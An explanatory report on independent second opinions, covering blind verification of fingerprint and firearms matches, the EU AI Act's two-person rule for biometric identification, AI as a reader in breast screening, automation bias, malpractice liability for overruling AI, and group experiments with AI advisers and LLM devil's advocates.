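A blind check is useful only if the second examiner doesn't independently make the same mistake. With FBI support, Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, without showing them one another's conclusions. Five examiners declared a total of six false matches, an overall rate of 0.1%, and no two made the same one. A blind second examiner would therefore have exposed every false match. Examiners made the opposite mistake far more often, wrongly deciding that prints from the same finger came from different people in 7.5% of cases.

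Several months later, the same group retested 72 of the examiners on 25 pairs each (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). None of the four false matches in this part of the study recurred. The examiners repeated 30% of their own missed matches. A different examiner would have repeated 19% of them, so a blind check would have caught the other 81%.

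These figures also show that examiners' mistakes aren't fully independent. The retested examiners had originally missed 8.8% of true matches. If their misses had been independent, a second examiner would have repeated about 8.8% of them, but Ulery and colleagues estimate 19%. Some prints are hard for everyone. A blind check would still reduce the share of true matches that both examiners missed to about 1.7% (0.088 × 0.19), if the laboratory checked exclusions as well as matches. The FBI rule in the Mayfield case covered only matches.

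Six false matches are too few to show that a second examiner never repeats the first one's false match, and firearms examiners clearly do. Scurich and Albright analyse a 2023 proficiency test in which about 280 firearms examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, and one was easy to rule out. For the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19% of the time and gave an inconclusive answer about half the time. If a laboratory had picked a blind second examiner at random from this group, that examiner would have repeated a false match about one time in five. A professional association's committee found that some of the errors came from examiners who had misunderstood their laboratories' rules on inconclusive answers and guessed, and blind verification can't correct a misunderstanding that both examiners share.

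Other experiments have changed what examiners know about an earlier conclusion. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each had matched in real casework years before. A colleague falsely told the examiners, who didn't recognise the prints, that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one still declared a match. The sample was tiny, and without a control group some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. But the examiners had little to gain socially by reversing themselves, so the result suggests that knowing an earlier conclusion can change examiners' judgement as well as discourage them from dissenting.

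Evidence from actual casework is closer to an FBI verifier's situation. In a study of firearms examinations that Scurich and Albright cite, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were about five times as high when the check was blind. For example, if non-blind checkers disagreed in 10% of cases, blind checkers would disagree in about 36%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher status. As with the senior chairs on the Swiss asylum panels, this could reflect fear of contradicting a senior colleague or reasonable trust in that colleague's experience. More disagreement isn't necessarily better, because in casework nobody knows for certain which examiner was correct.

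In a Miami-Dade police study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff tested examiners under biased and unbiased conditions on fingerprints whose source was known. After verification by independent reviewers, examiners made no false matches and missed 3% of true ones, according to *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, which supported the research.

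Real casework may produce more errors than these tests. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that much of the research comes from one group working with the FBI, that the prints tend to be better than those from crime scenes, and that the examiners know they are being tested. Examiners who expect a researcher to score their answers may have more reason to be careful than a verifier with a heavy caseload.

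### Pooling judgements about faces

A blind check uses the second opinion to accept or reject the first. Researchers have also tried averaging several opinions about photographs of faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked 184 people to rate how likely it was that each of the same twenty pairs of photographs showed the same face. The participants included 57 professional facial examiners and 13 super-recognisers, people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces.

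The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| Group | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers (less specialised professionals) | 0.87 |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
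| Best of four algorithms | 0.96 |

Averaging the ratings of several examiners raised the median accuracy score. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's raised it to 1.0, which was better than combining two examiners. The combination could still make mistakes in practice despite scoring 1.0 on twenty pairs of faces, especially after a search through millions of faces has picked out the closest lookalikes. Algorithms have also changed a great deal since 2018.

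Averaging helps because one judge's errors partly cancel another's. If two ratings have errors of the same variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the average of the two has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two examiners' judgments halves the variance if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0). It removes only a tenth of the variance when ρ = 0.8, and none if the second examiner copies the first (ρ = 1). An algorithm may be a better partner than a second examiner because it is likely to make different mistakes.

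In the experiment, the examiners gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's, and the researchers combined the two sets afterwards. In normal use, a person sees the face-search system's candidate before deciding whether to confirm it, so the person's errors are likely to become more correlated with the system's.

### Two people under Article 14(5)

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification systems recognise people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database.

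Both examiners must confirm a match, so either one can block it, as on a panel where one objection is enough. If each catches 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, two examiners working independently let through 4% of false matches and block 19% of true ones. If the second examiner copies the first, they let through 20% of false matches and block 10% of true ones.

The difference between 4% and 20% depends on what "separately" means, which the Act doesn't define. The word plausibly rules out a joint review with a single confirmation, but it doesn't clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first person's answer before giving her own. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically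 recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Unless the software hides the first answer, such a log can prove only that two people confirmed a match, not that the second person reached her answer independently.

The FBI's procedure in 2004 would have met this standard on a loose reading. A computer search returned Mayfield as a candidate, and two qualified examiners, Green and Massey, each compared the prints and confirmed the match. On a stricter reading, "separately" means without knowing the other person's conclusion, and the standard would have required a blind check.

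Even under a strict reading of the Act, both people know that the system has proposed a match, because they have to verify it. An organisation could reduce the influence of that proposal by mixing the system's candidate with several lookalikes, hiding the similarity scores, and letting each person choose one face or reject them all. The Act doesn't require this, and it would make the checks take longer.

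The main exception to Article 14(5) is that the two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could remove the second check in the fields where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26(10) would still forbid police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded material, but one person's review might be enough to satisfy that. Article 14(5) doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport.

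The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that this date applies to the systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The rules will apply to high-risk systems built into other products from 2 August 2028.

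## Breast screening with AI as one of the readers

Breast screening programmes in several European countries have two people judge every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Some have tried AI in place of one reader, or as a third. It is more often possible to learn who was right in screening than in fingerprint casework, because a missed cancer tends to be found within a few years.

### How a lone objection reaches the panel

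In the UK, the National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two readers each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe two ways of reaching a final decision. Some centres send a case to a further review, called arbitration, only when the readers disagree. Others also review the cases that both readers would recall. In the German programme that Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a case goes to a consensus conference if either reader rates it suspicious. The two readers and a programme director then decide together.

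Objecting takes very little effort under these rules. A reader who sees something suspicious flags the case and moves on, and the other reader can't stop the case from reaching the panel. The screening reader also objects before there is any decision to oppose, whereas an appeals judge who dissents has already lost the argument and must write an opinion.

One objection is therefore enough to escalate a case, but the panel can still dismiss it. The woman then gets the same all-clear as if nobody had flagged her mammogram. The panel exists to spare healthy women needless tests, but it sometimes dismisses flags that were right. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined cancers that appeared between screening rounds in a Swiss programme. At the previous screening, radiologists had flagged something and discussed it at a consensus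 conference in 26.1% of these cases, but had investigated further in only 13.5%. So the panel had dismissed a flag in about one case in eight, although some of those flags may have concerned a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast.

The first two opinions aren't always independent. In four of the five UK screening services covered by *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, readers did not work blind to each other's opinions. Without blind verification, a second reader may know that she is contradicting a colleague.

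### Trials with AI as a reader

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Earlier results showed that reading with AI support involved 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers, as ICT&Health reported in *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

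The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 of every 1,000 without it, or about 82 women against 93, according to HealthDay (2026). The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no worse than double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. But the software both determined how many people read an image and marked where they should look, so the trial can't show what radiologists did when they disagreed with the software.

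In the ScreenTrustCAD study, between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists at Capio S:t Göran hospital in Stockholm read each of nearly 55,000 mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, the case went to a consensus discussion. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* The hospital now uses AI in all its screening and reports slightly fewer recalls and slightly more cancers found.

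Lehnen and colleagues used the same three-reader design for 15,356 women in Germany in 2023 and 2024. The radiologists' flags led to 105 cancer diagnoses, and the AI's flags led to ten more. To find those ten, the consensus conference discussed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403 and recalled 838 women instead of 689. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a low-risk type. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be careful about removing a human reader.

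Lehnen and colleagues also cite a Hungarian programme in which a single radiologist, instead of a panel, reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. The programme found 7% more cancers than double reading alone. A larger German study, in which AI helped the radiologists during their first reading, found 17.6% more, but the confidence interval ran from about 5.5% to 30%. These results don't establish which arrangement is best.

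### Cases that only the AI flagged

In Stockholm and in the German three-reader study, the radiologists and the AI gave their first answers separately, so we can compare how the panels treated each one's objections. The Stockholm counts below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, with some cancer counts calculated from its percentages. The German counts are differences between totals that Lehnen and colleagues report.

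| Who flagged the case | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers found (share of recalls) | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10.1 |
| Stockholm, one radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 4.8 |
| Stockholm, both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14.3 |
| Stockholm, AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 96.5 |
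| Germany, AI only | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 (6.7%) | 11.6 |
| Germany, one or both radiologists but not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (39.8%) | 13 (3.1%) | 12.5 |

The Stockholm panel was a third as likely to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her as when only one radiologist had. Yet it found twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI, from almost the same number of flags. The German panel recalled women less than half as often when only the AI had flagged them as when radiologists had, and found about as many cancers per flag. The German comparison favors the radiologists because their figures include cases on which both of them agreed.

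The Stockholm panel gave a lot of weight to agreement between two radiologists. It recalled 57.2% of the women whom both radiologists but not the AI had flagged, and only 2.5% of those it recalled had cancer. It recalled 38.6% of the women whom one radiologist and the AI had flagged, and a quarter of those it recalled had cancer. Karin Dembrower, who led the study, said on the hospital's website that radiologists tend to agree with each other and see the same things. If so, their errors are correlated, and a second radiologist's flag adds less evidence than the panel seems to assume.

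Dembrower and colleagues concluded that radiologists rely less on the AI than on one another. The costs of dissent may help explain this. A panel that dismisses a radiologist's flag contradicts a colleague, who in the German programme is present and can explain what she saw. Dismissing the AI's flag offends nobody. Collegiality discourages objections in the courts, but here it may protect objections raised by a person. None of the studies measured this effect, and there are other reasons to dismiss an AI's flag.

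The high cancer rate among the recalled women doesn't prove that the panel was too strict with the AI. Perhaps only 86 of the AI's cases had a visible sign of cancer, and the panel picked out exactly those. Whether it was too strict depends on the cancer rate among the other 1,800. If that rate was 0.1%, recalling them all would have found about two cancers. If it was 3%, recalling them would have found 54, and 3% was about the cancer rate among women the panel recalled on one radiologist's flag. The researchers acknowledged that the signs in the AI's cases may have been harder to see. When they published, they had not yet checked how many of the women developed cancer later.

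The AI's lead also shrinks when only invasive cancers count. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had an invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. That works out at roughly eleven women against eight. Most of the extra cancers the AI found were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do.

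### Whether panels are right to overrule the AI

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from two London screening centres and records of which women developed cancer within 39 months, follow-up that the Stockholm study lacked. Some of the researchers work for Google, which made the AI they tested. After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women. One arm used the decisions of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's normal rules. Their decisions did not affect any patient.

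After arbitration, the two arms did about equally well, with the AI arm catching 49.2% of cancers and the human arm 48.0%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that doctors found only later, some of which nobody could have seen at the time. The AI reduced the number of readings by 46%, after allowing for the women whose images it couldn't process, who would still need two readers. But it moved some of the work to the panels, as arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that reviewed every recall and by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements. The researchers estimate the centres would still save 36% to 44% of reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading.

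The pairs who arbitrated discarded 75% of the early warnings in the AI arm and 59% in the human arm. Among 371 women whose cancer came to light only after the screening, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124, of whom 31 were still flagged after arbitration. The two human readers had flagged 51, of whom 21 were still flagged.

The arbitrators discarded false alarms (73% in the AI arm and 60% in the human arm) at almost the same rates as flags for cancers that came to light later, so for those cancers they did hardly better than chance. They did far better with the cancers that the original screening had found, keeping more than nine in ten of those flags in both arms.

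Altogether, the pairs overruled 93 correct AI flags and 2,307 wrong ones, avoiding about 25 false alarms for each correct flag they rejected. Of the women whose AI flags they overruled, 3.9% had cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. The 3.9% rate is close to the cancer rate among women whom the Stockholm and German panels recalled on radiologists' flags.

But recalling the overruled women wouldn't have found all 93 cancers. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong place. Allowing for these misplaced marks alone lowers the 3.9% to a little over 2%. Further tests might also have shown nothing in a woman whose cancer appeared three years later. Panels therefore have reason to be somewhat suspicious of a lone AI flag. But the evidence doesn't justify the Stockholm panel's threefold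 difference in recall rates, which would make sense only if a lone radiologist's flag were much more likely to be right than a lone AI flag.

Some of the readers' doubts about the AI were specific. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI doesn't analyse earlier images, but the readers may have seen from them that nothing had changed. The AI also draws a box around a suspicious area without giving a reason or a score, so it can't answer an objection as a colleague could. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" it, and only five trusted it more.

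A panel could also learn from experience to expect false alarms. About 93% of the cases that the pairs arbitrated were negative. In real screening, a panel that wrongly dismisses a flag may not find out for years. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers which women later had cancer, and having the AI compare earlier images and show how confident it is.

### Seeing the AI's answer before or after reading

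In Stockholm and Germany, the radiologists recorded their own views before they saw the AI's. When radiologists see the AI's answer first, they tend to agree with it even when it is wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and made many mistakes, so the size of the drop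 can't be generalised to a real screening programme.

None of these radiologists had to contradict a colleague or face a panel, so the costs of dissent explain little of the effect. Part of it seems to arise while they are looking at the images, before they have any disagreement to suppress. In another mammography study, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave an all-clear. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

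False alarms can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings either way. With only 30 readings in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

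The designers of the MASAI trial showed radiologists the AI's output in the hope of creating what Lehnen and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. The trial's results suggest that, with good software, the benefits of seeing the AI's answer first can outweigh the harms.

Showing the AI's answer after the reader has made an initial decision preserves the reader's own view, and it needn't take longer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine animals' X-rays, seeing the AI's findings either from the start or only after making a provisional decision. To the researchers' surprise, the radiologists did not take longer when they decided first.

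A reader can still defer to the AI at the second step. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI. When they changed a rating, they said it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. But because the first answers are on record, the hospital can count the changes and check later whether they were improvements.

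### What mock jurors make of a radiologist who overrules an AI

Radiologists may also agree with an AI to protect themselves from lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein that asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

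The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference of about 25 percentage points comes from having disagreed with the AI instead of agreeing with it. It makes overruling an AI's warning even riskier for the radiologist than following one. The experiment didn't test a radiologist who follows a false alarm, but a patient who has had an unnecessary scan seldom has an injury worth suing over. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that when radiologists are reluctant to disagree with the AI, patients suffer anxiety and extra tests.

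Jurors also hear about an overruled AI only when it was right and a patient came to harm. In the London study, about 96% of the AI flags that arbitrators overruled were false alarms, but a lawsuit would concern one of the other 4%. Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong helped radiologists in Bernstein's experiment. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

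Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer also reduced the blame. In a second experiment with 282 participants, the AI flagged the brain scan and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's answer in view, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it. The lower rate is about the same as when no AI was involved, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

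The radiologist who read first also read twice, so participants may have been rewarding an independent first opinion or just a second look. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice will take longer but should reduce liability. The veterinary study suggests the extra time may be small, although its participants weren't reading brain scans in an emergency department.

These percentages don't measure a radiologist's chance of losing in court. Participants read a short story in which the patient had already come to harm, and each answered alone, whereas a jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The comparison between versions of the story is more reliable than any single percentage because participants were randomly assigned to a version.

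The kind of advice also matters. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the story, an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

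| Dose the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

When the treatment was the same, overruling the AI lowered a doctor's rating by 0.42 points. Doctors who rejected standard advice were rated lowest, because they departed from both the AI and normal practice. Doctors who rejected unusual advice were rated about the same as those who accepted it (5.03 against 5.16), because giving the standard dose offset most of the penalty for overruling the AI.

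German courts rely on medical experts whom the judge appoints, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than accepting it (6.03). When a radiologist overrules an AI, other doctors may therefore judge that decision partly by what the AI recommended.

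## Experiments with groups advised by AI and with panels of AI models

Experimenters can give the same case, with the same AI advice, to one person and to a group, which hospitals rarely do. They can also choose cases whose outcome is known and count how often individuals and groups accept wrong advice. The groups are usually strangers who meet online for about an hour, so dissent poses no risk to their careers, or only a simulated one.

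### One person or a group

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age and earlier offences, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used. After some practice, 93 people judged six cases alone. Another 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

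| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy between groups and individuals was too small to distinguish from chance. Groups followed COMPAS more often, which made them 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. COMPAS was correct for 56.7% of the defendants in the study, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The same deference would have helped with a better algorithm. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, groups would score about 72% and individuals 61%.

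However, the groups corrected only 32% of the algorithm's mistakes, while individuals corrected 47%. If three such individuals had voted separately, their majority would have corrected about 45%. This comparison is rough, because nearly half of the groups had only two members and some cases probably misled everyone. Still, discussion seems to have made the groups miss some mistakes that separate votes would have corrected.

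The chat logs suggest how the algorithm influenced groups. Some groups opened with its prediction, and some used it to break a deadlock. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote. Nobody in this experiment could record a dissent, and a member who held out kept everyone else waiting in the chatroom, so siding with the algorithm was an easy way to finish. The logs don't show how often this happened, and some groups never mentioned the algorithm at all.

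The one advantage of groups was that their members were more confident when they correctly rejected wrong advice, rating their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Being in a group may make it easier for people to stand by a decision to overrule an AI, even if it also makes them less likely to overrule it.

This early experiment used an algorithm that did little better than chance and participants who had no expertise. Also, 22 of the 93 individuals worked alone only because they couldn't find a group, which slightly weakens the random assignment. Newer studies of people working alone are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and people and AI together generally did better than either alone. People's initial confidence also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted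 Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own first answer and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. If this holds on committees, the members least sure of their own view would be the most likely to side with the AI.

### Advice from several AIs

An organisation can also give one reviewer several AI opinions. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 260 people in Japan, each of whom worked alone on 50 cases. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the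 time, and the language model GPT-4o wrote a short explanation to go with its advice.

In two of the tasks, three AIs helped more than one did. Average accuracy in the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy in the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. In the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no reliable difference. Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task.

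Participants behaved very differently when the three AIs agreed than when one dissented. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI majority's.

| Task | Kept a right answer, AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer, one AI dissenting | Corrected a wrong answer, AIs unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer, one AI dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
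| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it 79% of the time. One dissenting AI cut that to 40%, but it also made participants less willing to give up a wrong answer, and the two effects largely offset each other. In the income task, 57% of disagreements with a unanimous panel ended in a correct answer, compared with 51% of disagreements with a divided one. The gaps in the other two tasks were similarly small and also favoured the unanimous panel.

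Tsuchiya and Baba describe the switching as a mixture of conformity and sensible counting of votes. Counting could explain much of it. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a two-to-one majority. A participant who switches more readily for a unanimous panel may just be responding to better evidence. However, these AIs had learned from the same 500 examples, so 93% is probably too high for them.

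Participants also reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings for pushiness between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In some conditions, people who felt more pressure or thought the AIs more intelligent did switch more often, but the researchers tested many such correlations and found no link in most of them. In a second study with 88 new participants, they gave the AIs faces, names and a chatty tone, and accuracy and reliance stayed the same. Fear of annoying the AIs evidently had little to do with why people switched.

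The experiment can't isolate the effect of a dissenting AI, because the researchers didn't control when one would dissent. The AIs tended to agree on easier cases, so the columns of the table differ in their cases as well as their panels. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show some participants a unanimous panel and others a divided one for the same defendant.

### Devil's advocates

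If groups defer too readily, an obvious remedy is to assign one member, a devil's advocate, to argue against the answer the group favours. The assignment lowers the collegiality cost, since everyone knows that objecting is part of the job, and it gives that member time to look for grounds for objecting.

It also makes the objection less informative. Suppose 10% of drafts are bad, and a sincere reviewer objects to 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. When she objects, the chance that the draft is bad rises from 10% to 57%. A devil's advocate who objects to every draft leaves that chance at 10%, so colleagues can learn only from the argument, and they may not listen closely to an argument its author doesn't believe.

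In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite this research and suggest that people who are only playing a role struggle to argue creatively and persuasively. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the role can also threaten the group's acceptance of the advocate, so assigning it doesn't remove the collegiality cost entirely. Nemeth's finding concerns how well dissent influences a discussion, and experiments with AI advocates have tried to determine whether the group then makes a better decision.

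A language model doesn't risk losing its place in a group by disagreeing. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues used one, GPT-3.5-turbo, as a devil's advocate in the chatrooms of groups predicting reoffending. The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, which started with three members each. This time, each member recorded a prediction before seeing the advisory AI's, and the group decided by majority vote after the discussion. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, it challenged either the advisory AI's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

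Of the four versions, only the one that challenged the AI's prediction and kept replying produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. A standard deviation for a right-or-wrong answer is at most about 50 percentage points, so the estimated gain was at most about seven points, and the true gain could be close to zero. With four versions tested, one result this close to the significance threshold could also be luck.

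The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. The improvement came mainly from the kinds of defendants the AI had been trained on, although a good devil's advocate should have helped most with those left out. No version of the advocate reliably reduced the groups' acceptance of wrong predictions. The advocate had the AI's predictions but no information about the gap in its training data, so it had no particular basis for objecting more strongly in those cases.

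Challenging the majority had no detectable effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model's arguments weren't convincing enough, or that criticism of the members' own views discouraged them from talking. The advocate also repeated itself and asked about facts that nobody had, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". A manager who judged the advocate by how people felt about the meeting would have dropped the only version that seemed to work. Members of the groups that used that version, who were the most accurate and wrote the most, rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without an advocate did.

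### A junior member and three seniors

In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, no participant had power over another. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a simulated career risk. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay would depend on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount. The groups chose a team leader for promotion and a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors toward a cautious choice and the junior toward a bold one, so the junior usually started in a minority of one.

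Every group made one of the two decisions without AI. For the other, half of the groups had an AI that posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. In the remaining groups, the AI did the same, but the junior could also privately send it an objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell whether an objection came from the junior.

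Juniors who had the private channel rated their psychological safety (how safe they felt to disagree) at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 among juniors in discussions without AI, even though the channel should have made dissent safer. The AI that only made its own counterarguments left the rating about the same as without AI (4.08), but made juniors more satisfied with the process and the result. One junior said it helped not to be the only person who stood out.

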